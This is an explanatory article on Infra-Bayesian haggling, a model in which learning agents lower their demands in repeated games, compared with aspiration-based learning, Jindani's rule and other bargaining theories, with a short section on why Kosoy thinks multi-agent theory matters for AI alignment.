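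No outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma is best for both players. An agent's demand is the payoff it should get if the hypothesis it is currently acting on is true, and both agents start by demanding 3. The average payoffs they can reach form a quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). Both demands can last only if some point in this region gives each agent at least what it demands, and until then at least one agent's hypothesis will fail.

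An agent lowers its demand only when no surviving hypothesis is worth more. Where the agents settle therefore depends on how many ambitious hypotheses each has to get through. Gabor describes three paths:

| Alice's ambitious hypotheses, compared with Bob's | Where play settles | Average payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| About as many | Both cooperate | 2, 2 |
| Slightly fewer | Both cooperate in some rounds, only Bob defects in the others | For example 1.5, 2.25 |
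| Far fewer | Usually mutual defection | 1, 1, or possibly 1, 2.5 |

On the last path, Alice's demand has fallen to 1 while Bob still wants more than 2.5. She could accept a pattern in which he exploits her every other round, giving her 1 and him 2.5. But ⊤ is also worth 1, it is very simple, and nothing can refute it. Once she draws it, she defects forever, and Bob's demand eventually has to fall to 1 as well.

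Demands fall slowly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a terminal that gives no reward until the agent enters a secret string of n + 1 bits. Kosoy's example takes only about n bits to describe, and the agent can always start again within n + 1 steps, but the time needed to find the password grows like 2ⁿ. For a 20-bit password, an agent needs about half a million attempts on average. In the stag hunt, the agents avoid this delay because any two passwords will do if the agents finish them together. They can't avoid it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because before Alice demands less than 3, she has to refute every hypothesis of the form "after this password, Bob will let me exploit him forever". If her machines may have 30 states, this takes at least 37 million rounds, for the same reason that her passwords lasted so long before. She must be patient enough that all those rounds have little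 effect on her overall payoff.

Gabor admits two gaps in the argument that the agents will settle once their demands are compatible. The first is that the passwords they need may no longer be usable. Suppose Alice enters "defect, cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate" in the hope of exploiting Bob afterwards. Her first three actions are the password drawn above. If Bob defects when she cooperates in the fourth round, he refutes the hypothesis that the shorter password leads to mutual cooperation. Since she has to enter all the long passwords while her demand is high, few short ones are likely to remain usable, and nobody has shown that enough long ones will.

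The other gap is that the agents' cycles must be in step. Mutual cooperation is the same in every round, but a pattern of three cooperative rounds and one exploitative round has four possible starting points, and the agents must start at the same one. They must also follow the same pattern. Alice can average 2 through mutual cooperation, or by exploiting Bob twice and then letting him exploit her once. The exploitative pattern gives Bob an average of only 1, so it won't work if he demands 2.

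To fix this, Gabor suggests relaxed password hypotheses, which allow small deviations from the final cycle that don't change its value. For instance, where Alice expects Bob to exploit her, a strict hypothesis requires him to defect, so he would refute it by cooperating. A relaxed hypothesis allows either action and has the same value, because Alice plans for the worst case anyway. Relaxed hypotheses are harder to refute by accident, but they don't synchronize the players' cycles, so Bob may still defect in a round where Alice needs him to cooperate. Gabor only hopes that there are enough relaxed passwords.

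### The two-player conjecture and the Schelling Pub

Gabor conjectures that in any two-player game the agents end in one of two kinds of stable cycle. Either the outcome is close to Pareto-optimal, or one agent gets its maximin value and the other plays a best response to that agent's strategy. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example of the second kind. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy calls the argument for convergence "pretty informal" and adds that there isn't yet even a rigorous conjecture.

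A version of the battle of the sexes that Gabor calls the Schelling Pub illustrates one thing that is missing. Two friends, Alice and Bob, want to meet. Alice prefers pub X and Bob prefers pub Y, but each would rather be together in the other pub than alone in their favourite. For each friend, meeting in their favourite pub might be worth 3, meeting in the other 2, sitting alone in their favourite 1, and sitting alone in the other 0. Gabor expects haggling to produce a Pareto-optimal mixture of meeting at X and meeting at Y.

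But suppose each agent has only three hypotheses: the other always goes to X, the other always goes to Y, and ⊤. On the first evening Alice goes to X and Bob goes to Y, each expecting the other to be there. On the second, Alice expects Bob at Y and Bob expects Alice at X, so they swap pubs and miss each other again. Each agent now has only ⊤ left, so from then on it goes to its favourite pub alone and gets 1. This is far from Pareto-optimal, and neither agent is playing a best response, since either could get 2 by joining the other. The conjecture therefore needs some condition on how rich the agents' hypotheses are, as the stag-hunt conjecture does.

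If Alice alone falls back on ⊤, things go much better. She goes to X every evening, Bob learns this and joins her, and they get 3 and 2 respectively. This outcome is Pareto-optimal even though Alice was only playing for her maximin value of 1.

Haggling may also explain some Schelling points, which are outcomes that people choose because they seem natural to coordinate on. In Gabor's example, three players each write down the letters A, B and C in some order, and win a prize if all three orders match. Most people choose ABC. For haggling agents, the prize is the same whichever order they match on, so their choice depends on their prior, and a simplicity prior favours ABC. If each player chose at random, they would agree with probability 1/36, or about 0.03. If each chose ABC with probability 0.7 and the other orders equally often, they would agree with probability of about 0.34. The explanation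 assumes that the agents find the same things simple, which depends on the languages in which they describe their hypotheses.

### Does stubbornness pay?

On the middle path in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob gets 2.25 and Alice 1.5 only because Bob has more ambitious hypotheses to get through. Designers therefore have a reason to give their agents stubborn priors. They could prevent this by agreeing on priors in advance, but one attraction of haggling was that it needs no such agreement.

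Stubbornness can backfire. If Bob is much more stubborn than Alice, she reaches ⊤ first and he ends up with 1, when a less stubborn prior would have given him 2. In the Schelling Pub, stubbornness may not help, because the agent that gives up first and falls back on ⊤ gets its favourite pub. A stubborn agent also spends longer in unprofitable rounds. But the theory takes γ to 1 while holding the hypotheses fixed, and in that limit even a very long delay doesn't reduce an agent's overall payoff.

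A designer could also build an agent that doesn't haggle. Suppose Bob is a fixed machine that repeats three rounds of cooperation and two of defection as long as Alice always cooperates, and punishes any defection long enough to make it unprofitable. If Alice always cooperates, she averages 1.2 and Bob averages 2.4. If her hypotheses include this machine and no true hypothesis about Bob guarantees her more, Proposition 1 guarantees her 1.2, which she gets by giving in. She could protect herself by leaving such machines out of her hypotheses, but she would then probably end up with 1 when she met one.

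Game theorists know this advantage of inflexibility well. Aumann and Sorin show that in the battle of the sexes each player can force the other to accept the first player's favourite outcome by posing as an automaton that always plays the same action. Both players can't succeed at this, so under Aumann and Sorin's assumptions the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. They also report Gilboa and Samet's result that when only one player is restricted to simple automata, that player gets the best deal available, because the unrestricted player adapts.

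It's harder to say how stubborn an agent should be. Some bargaining models give definite predictions when either side might be a stubborn type with a fixed demand. In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2022) lets the stubborn types choose their initial demands and finds that a rational bargainer can get any feasible payoff in equilibrium when stubborn types are rare.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* applies a similar worry to advanced AI systems. It argues that we have no strong reason to expect them to bargain similarly enough to make compatible demands, and that even agents able to make conditional commitments gain by limiting how much their decisions depend on each other's. Haggling addresses part of this worry, because each agent has finitely many hypotheses and so incompatible demands can't last forever. But the agents must be able to recover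 from the failed attempts, which they can't do if a single clash causes permanent damage.

Another approach is to limit the losses when players' demands conflict. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' strategies that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 gives them payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3), and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If they disagree because each insists on its favourite slot, both get 0.

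A renegotiating program first computes the outcome if both sides used their default strategies. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs select the same improvement, they play the improvement instead. Otherwise they play their defaults. In the example, they could replace any disagreement with slot 3.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about beliefs, a player never expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate up to the point where each player gets the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. One of these assumptions is that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. A player that worries about weakening its bargaining position can still be as stubborn as it likes about everything above that minimum.

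In the Schelling Pub, the floor is 2 for each friend, above the 1 they get by sitting alone. The floor is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because one efficient outcome gives a player 0, less than it can secure by defecting. Haggling agents couldn't use the method as it stands, since they see only each other's past actions and can't check what another agent would have done by default. Even players who can read each other's code may get no more than the floor, so the friends could be sure of spending the evening together but still disagree about which pub to go to.

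## More than two players, and how haggling compares with other theories

With three players, two can settle without the third, so *Infra-Bayesian haggling* predicts less for larger groups. If one outcome is best for everyone, Gabor expects any number of haggling agents to find it. In other games, they may lock in an outcome that is worse for every player than another they could have reached.

### How a coalition locks in

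As players lower their demands, a group of them can form a coalition once they have a joint strategy that meets each member's demand, whatever the outsiders do. Gabor expects the members to adopt that strategy and keep to it forever. For example, Alice may believe that after a certain password Bob will follow a pattern with her, and that Charlie may do anything. Nothing Charlie does can refute this belief, so if Bob does follow the pattern, Alice never has a reason to change her behaviour.

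Gabor considers two definitions of the payoffs that a coalition C can secure. Both concern lists v that contain a payoff vᵢ for each member i:

- v is in U(C) if the members have a probability distribution over their joint actions that gives each member i an average of at least vᵢ, whatever distribution the outsiders choose, provided that the outsiders' randomness is independent of the members'.
- v is in U′(C) if the members have a distribution that gives each member i at least vᵢ even when the outsiders' actions may be correlated with theirs.

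Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies as a team against Charlie. They show the same side of a coin, and each wins 1 if Charlie shows the other side and loses 1 if he matches them. If a hidden coin toss decides which side they show, each averages 0 whatever Charlie does, so (0, 0) is in U(C). If Charlie can correlate his choice with theirs, he can match them every time, so they can secure only −1 each.

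Gabor adopts the second definition because haggling agents don't toss coins. They can express a 50–50 mixture only as a cycle, such as heads, tails, heads, tails, which Charlie can learn and match. Gabor suggests that more sophisticated agents might use cryptography to secure everything in U(C). The second definition is also easier to calculate. Each joint action of the coalition gives a list of the worst payoff each member could get. The coalition can secure any weighted average of these lists, and anything lower.

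### Two games with three players

In the cake-splitting game, each of three players names one of the others. If two players name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets 0. Otherwise, everyone gets 1/3. All three start by demanding 5/12, and any two can secure it, so the haggling ends when two players settle on naming each other. This can happen at once, because if each player starts with a hypothesis like "Bob always names me" and is equally likely to pick either of the others, six of the eight possible combinations contain such a pair.

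The outcome is Pareto-optimal, since any other outcome is worse for at least one member of the pair. But a player who is equally likely to end up in any of the three positions expects only 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18, or about 0.28, which is less than the 1/3 that everyone gets when nobody pairs up. So all three would expect to do better if they avoided pairing. A single designer can't bring this about, because even if Alice is content with 1/3, Bob and Charlie can still name each other and leave her with 0.

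In Gabor's other example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If their requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3), they get what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets 0, whatever he asked for. In all other cases nobody gets anything. At first all three demand 3. Alice and Bob could both have 3 if Charlie asked for 1, but he also demands 3. If their demands fall at similar rates, Alice and Bob reach 2 while Charlie still wants more than 1. They then keep asking for 2, and play settles at (2, 2, 0), although (3, 3, 1) is better for all three.

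This result is sensitive to timing. The players could average 2 each by alternating between (3, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3), so this cycle satisfies everyone when all three demands reach 2. If Charlie's demand falls a little faster than the others', they can agree earlier. For instance, three rounds of (3, 3, 1) followed by two of (1, 1, 3) give Alice and Bob 2.2 each and Charlie 1.8. But all three players would have to start the same cycle at the same time, whereas Alice and Bob only need to keep asking for 2.

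### Haggling equilibrium

Once the first coalition has settled on a strategy, an outsider's hypothesis can survive only if it is compatible with that strategy. The remaining players keep haggling, taking the strategy as given, and a second coalition forms when its members can secure their demands. This continues until every player belongs to a coalition, possibly of one.

A stable outcome is thus a sequence of coalitions C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ that together include every player once. Each coalition Cₘ must meet two conditions:

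1. Given the strategies of the earlier coalitions, Cₘ can secure its members' demands, in the sense of U′, whatever the remaining players do.
2. No group could have secured more for each of its own members at that stage. Otherwise that group would have formed instead.

The second condition must apply only to groups within Cₘ. If it covered all the players still free, it would rule out (2, 2, 0), because Alice, Bob and Charlie together could secure (3, 3, 1). They don't form that coalition because Charlie is still demanding too much when Alice and Bob lock in.

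In a review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy calls such an outcome a "haggling equilibrium". For two players, the definition yields the two cases of Gabor's conjecture. If the players form one coalition, each gets at least its maximin value and they couldn't both get more. If they form separate coalitions, the first player gets only its maximin value and the second plays a best response.

Kosoy contrasts this with Nash equilibrium. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the folk theorem allows Nash equilibria throughout the area between (1, 1) and the Pareto-optimal payoffs. The haggling equilibria are only the point (1, 1) and the outer edge of that area, which runs from (2.5, 1) through (2, 2) to (1, 2.5).

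A two-player game always has a Pareto-efficient haggling equilibrium. If both players use their maximin strategies, each gets at least its maximin value, and some efficient outcome is at least as good for both. Kosoy doesn't know whether larger games always have one, because an outcome acceptable to every individual may not be acceptable to every pair. Suppose any two of three players can divide a prize between themselves as they like. However the three divide it, some pair could take more for both its members, so a coalition of all three is never stable. The first pair to agree takes the whole prize, which is still efficient. In other games, a pair that has to guard against the third player may commit to an inefficient outcome.

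The definition describes where play could stop but doesn't establish whether the algorithm gets there. Nobody seems to have published a proof, a simulation or a refutation of Gabor's conjectures since 2024.

### Agents that lower their aspirations

Kosoy's review mentions that "aspiration-based" learning is somewhat similar to haggling. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse one such method, the S-algorithm. Each agent has an aspiration level, which should start high. If its last reward was at least as high as its aspiration, it repeats its last action. Otherwise it picks an action at random. It then updates its aspiration:

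new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × reward.

Suppose two such agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have aspirations between 1 and 2. Only mutual cooperation satisfies them both, and once they happen to cooperate in the same round, they never stop. But their aspirations may fall below 1 before that happens, and mutual defection would then satisfy them too. Even if an agent earns nothing, its aspiration takes at least 69 rounds to fall from 2 to 1 with λ = 0.99, and at least 693 with λ = 0.999. Slower learning therefore gives the agents more chances to find cooperation.

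These agents need less information than haggling agents, because they observe only their own rewards. Even so, Crandall and Goodrich prove more than Gabor does. They show that in every two-player game, there is a range of aspirations from which the agents very probably reach a nearly efficient joint action if they learn slowly enough. But "efficient" here only means that no other single joint action is clearly better for both. A satisfied S-agent repeats one action, so the two friends in the Schelling Pub would always meet at the same pub, whereas haggling agents could settle into alternating between the pubs.

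An opponent can also exploit an S-agent by raising its aspiration. In one of Crandall and Goodrich's examples, the agent can guarantee itself 2 per round by always choosing action B. The opponent lets it earn 3 for a while, which lifts its aspiration above 2, and then cuts its reward to 2. The dissatisfied agent tries action A and loses 9. Crandall and Goodrich remove this weakness in a modified algorithm, which provably earns nearly the pure-strategy maximin value against any opponent. Haggling agents don't have this weakness, because they never return to a refuted hypothesis, so their demands never rise.

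With three or more players, S-agents can form coalitions too. Crandall and Goodrich call it "collusion" when some players become satisfied with their own actions whatever the others do, which may rule out every efficient outcome. They generated random games and counted those in which no combination of starting aspirations avoids collusion or a similar trap. For three players with two actions each, this happened in 2.62% of games with two possible payoff values and 0.38% of games with ten. With four or more actions, they found no such games.

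These figures are only mildly encouraging for haggling. The game in which Alice, Bob and Charlie ask for 1, 2 or 3 would count as a success, because S-agents can reach (3, 3, 1) if Charlie starts with an aspiration of 1 and the others start with 3. But if all three start with high aspirations, they will probably stop at (2, 2, 0), as haggling agents do.

DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, say the main advantage of the S-algorithm is that agents needn't know each other's rewards, so their users can keep their goals private. They add that an efficient outcome may be unfair, and that the time needed to reach it grows exponentially with the number of players. Haggling shares this advantage and both drawbacks. But aspiration-based methods are further along in dealing with noise. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with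 Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) analyses agents that receive noisy rewards and derives a criterion for when they settle on efficient outcomes. The analysis covers games in which players can reach an equilibrium by improving their actions one at a time.

### Agents that test their models

The economist Sam Jindani has a learning rule for two players that is closer to haggling, because the players form models of each other and reject those that fail. Jindani (2024) presents the rule in *Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games*, a talk based on Jindani's 2022 article. Each player has a model of the other's strategy and usually plays an approximate best response to it. Strategies depend only on the last few rounds and always give every action at least a small probability. From time to time, a player collects data over many rounds and compares the observed frequencies with the model.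 If they differ too much, the player draws a new model and response at random, without ruling any out.

Even when a model passes the test, the player abandons it with probability ε^f(v), where ε is a small number, v is the player's average payoff during the test, and f increases with v. Players with low payoffs therefore experiment much more often. Jindani proves that, with suitable parameters, the players spend almost all their time near a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response after every possible history. Their payoffs are close to the efficient pair (x₁, x₂) for which f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂).

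Jindani illustrates this with a lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 0. Player 1 gets 5 for defecting alone and player 2 gets 3, while the cooperator loses 1. Let f be a player's payoff as a fraction of the most it could get without pushing the other's average below 0. That maximum is 4 for player 1 and 8/3 for player 2. Under mutual cooperation the fractions are 0.5 and 0.75, whereas at average payoffs of (2.4, 1.6) both are 0.6. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰, player 1 experiments with probability 10⁻⁵ under mutual cooperation, but each player experiments with probability only 10⁻⁶ at (2.4, 1.6), so that arrangement lasts much longer. It is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, which gives both players the same fraction of their maximum. If f is simply the payoff, the players settle at (2, 2) instead.

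Jindani's theorem covers random behaviour and selects one efficient outcome, and Gabor has not proved either result for haggling. The theorem also explains why players end up with forgiving strategies. If both use a slightly noisy version of Grim that remembers one round, a single accidental defection starts mutual defection, but returning to cooperation takes two simultaneous accidents. The players therefore spend most of their time defecting, earn little and soon experiment again. Gabor has to rule out such traps by requiring hypotheses to be resettable.

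However, the theorem applies only to two players who both follow the rule, and only if some efficient outcome satisfies f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂). It also describes only the very long run, and the players never settle permanently. The rule still leaves players an incentive to be stubborn, because the player who is harder to satisfy gets more. In the lopsided game, for example, if player 1 judges its payoff as a fraction of 4 while player 2 uses its payoff directly, the condition selects (3.2, 0.8).

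### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, study agents with limited computing power that face a long series of decisions. In their theory, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" must not, on average, overestimate its rewards in the long run. It must also not keep rejecting a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, unless tests show that the rewards fall short of the promises by an ever-growing total.

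Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by running an auction among the hypotheses. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder, then subtracts the promised reward from that hypothesis's account and adds the actual reward. As in haggling, the agent tests ambitious hypotheses first. But each account also receives small allowances whose total grows without limit, so the agent never permanently discards a hypothesis.

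Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two of these agents playing each other. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than their pure-strategy maximin values, some pair of agents converges to play arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, each agent in any such pair gets at least its maximin value if both agents consider a few simple hypotheses.

The agents can therefore learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. This is possible because an agent judges a hypothesis only by the rewards it actually receives. If Bob happens to defect whenever Alice tests defection, she finds that defecting gives her a reward of 1 and cooperating gives her 2. But the theorem also allows outcomes barely better than mutual defection. It shows that cooperation is possible but not when to expect it, and haggling is meant to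 fill that gap.

### Why Kosoy thinks it matters

In the review, Kosoy calls interaction between agents one of the most confusing problems in the theory of intelligence and lists several ways it bears on AI alignment. An AI and its user are themselves two interacting agents. An AI that serves several users has to reconcile their aims, and it may have to represent a user in dealings with others. If there are many powerful AI systems, they will have to deal with each other, and a system that improves itself has to deal with its successors. Even an AI with one user may face a bargaining problem if it is unsure what the user values, because it has to weigh the interests of the different people the user might be.

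Haggling fits two AI systems better than it fits a person dealing with an AI. Two AI systems might be able to play through millions of failed rounds, but a person could not.

Kosoy has also proposed five possible answers to how far a theory of several agents can go, each with the name of an imaginary world:

| World | What is true there |
|---|---|
| Nihiland | There is no coherent theory even of a single agent. |
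| Discordia | There is a theory of single agents but none of several agents. |
| Linguistica | There is a theory of several agents, but it gives strong guarantees only between agents of the same type. |
| Economica | One theory covers all types of agent, but it needs requirements that make sense only for agents who interact. |
| Harmonia | The requirements for a good single agent already guarantee good results when several interact. |

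Kosoy considers the first two quite unlikely and the other three plausible. Reflective oracles would belong in Linguistica, since agents with different oracles have no guarantee of getting along. Haggling could lead to either Economica or Harmonia. In Economica, theorists would directly require convergence to a haggling equilibrium and look for efficient algorithms that achieve it. In Harmonia, they would derive this convergence from requirements on single agents, such as regret bounds.

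Regret bounds alone can't be enough for Harmonia. When Alice and Bob had only three hypotheses each in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both satisfied the guarantee for single learners and still defected forever. Deriving Harmonia would require a further condition, perhaps on how rich the agents' hypotheses are. Kosoy's phrase "robust regret bounds and maybe more?" allows for such a condition.

### Opponents who meet only once

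Because haggling works by trial and error and involves no theory of mind, Alice may come to cooperate with Bob without learning anything about what he wants or how he decides. This does little harm while she keeps playing against the same Bob, but what she has learned won't help her with anyone else.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes a problem with population games, in which each agent meets a new opponent in every round and can see the opponent's internal state, including its past experience. Two agents who happen to cooperate can't lock in that outcome, because they face different opponents in the next round. Gabor suggests hypotheses in which a growing share of the population is cooperative, but doesn't develop the idea.

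Kosoy thinks that haggling could also apply to some games that are played only once. An agent could go through the rounds in its own reasoning before it acts, using extra computation in place of repeated play. The problem is harder when agents meet only once and can read each other's source code, but first have to learn what such code means by dealing with many different agents. Kosoy believes that a solution exists and expects it to look more like a theory of mind, but so far has only vague ideas about it.
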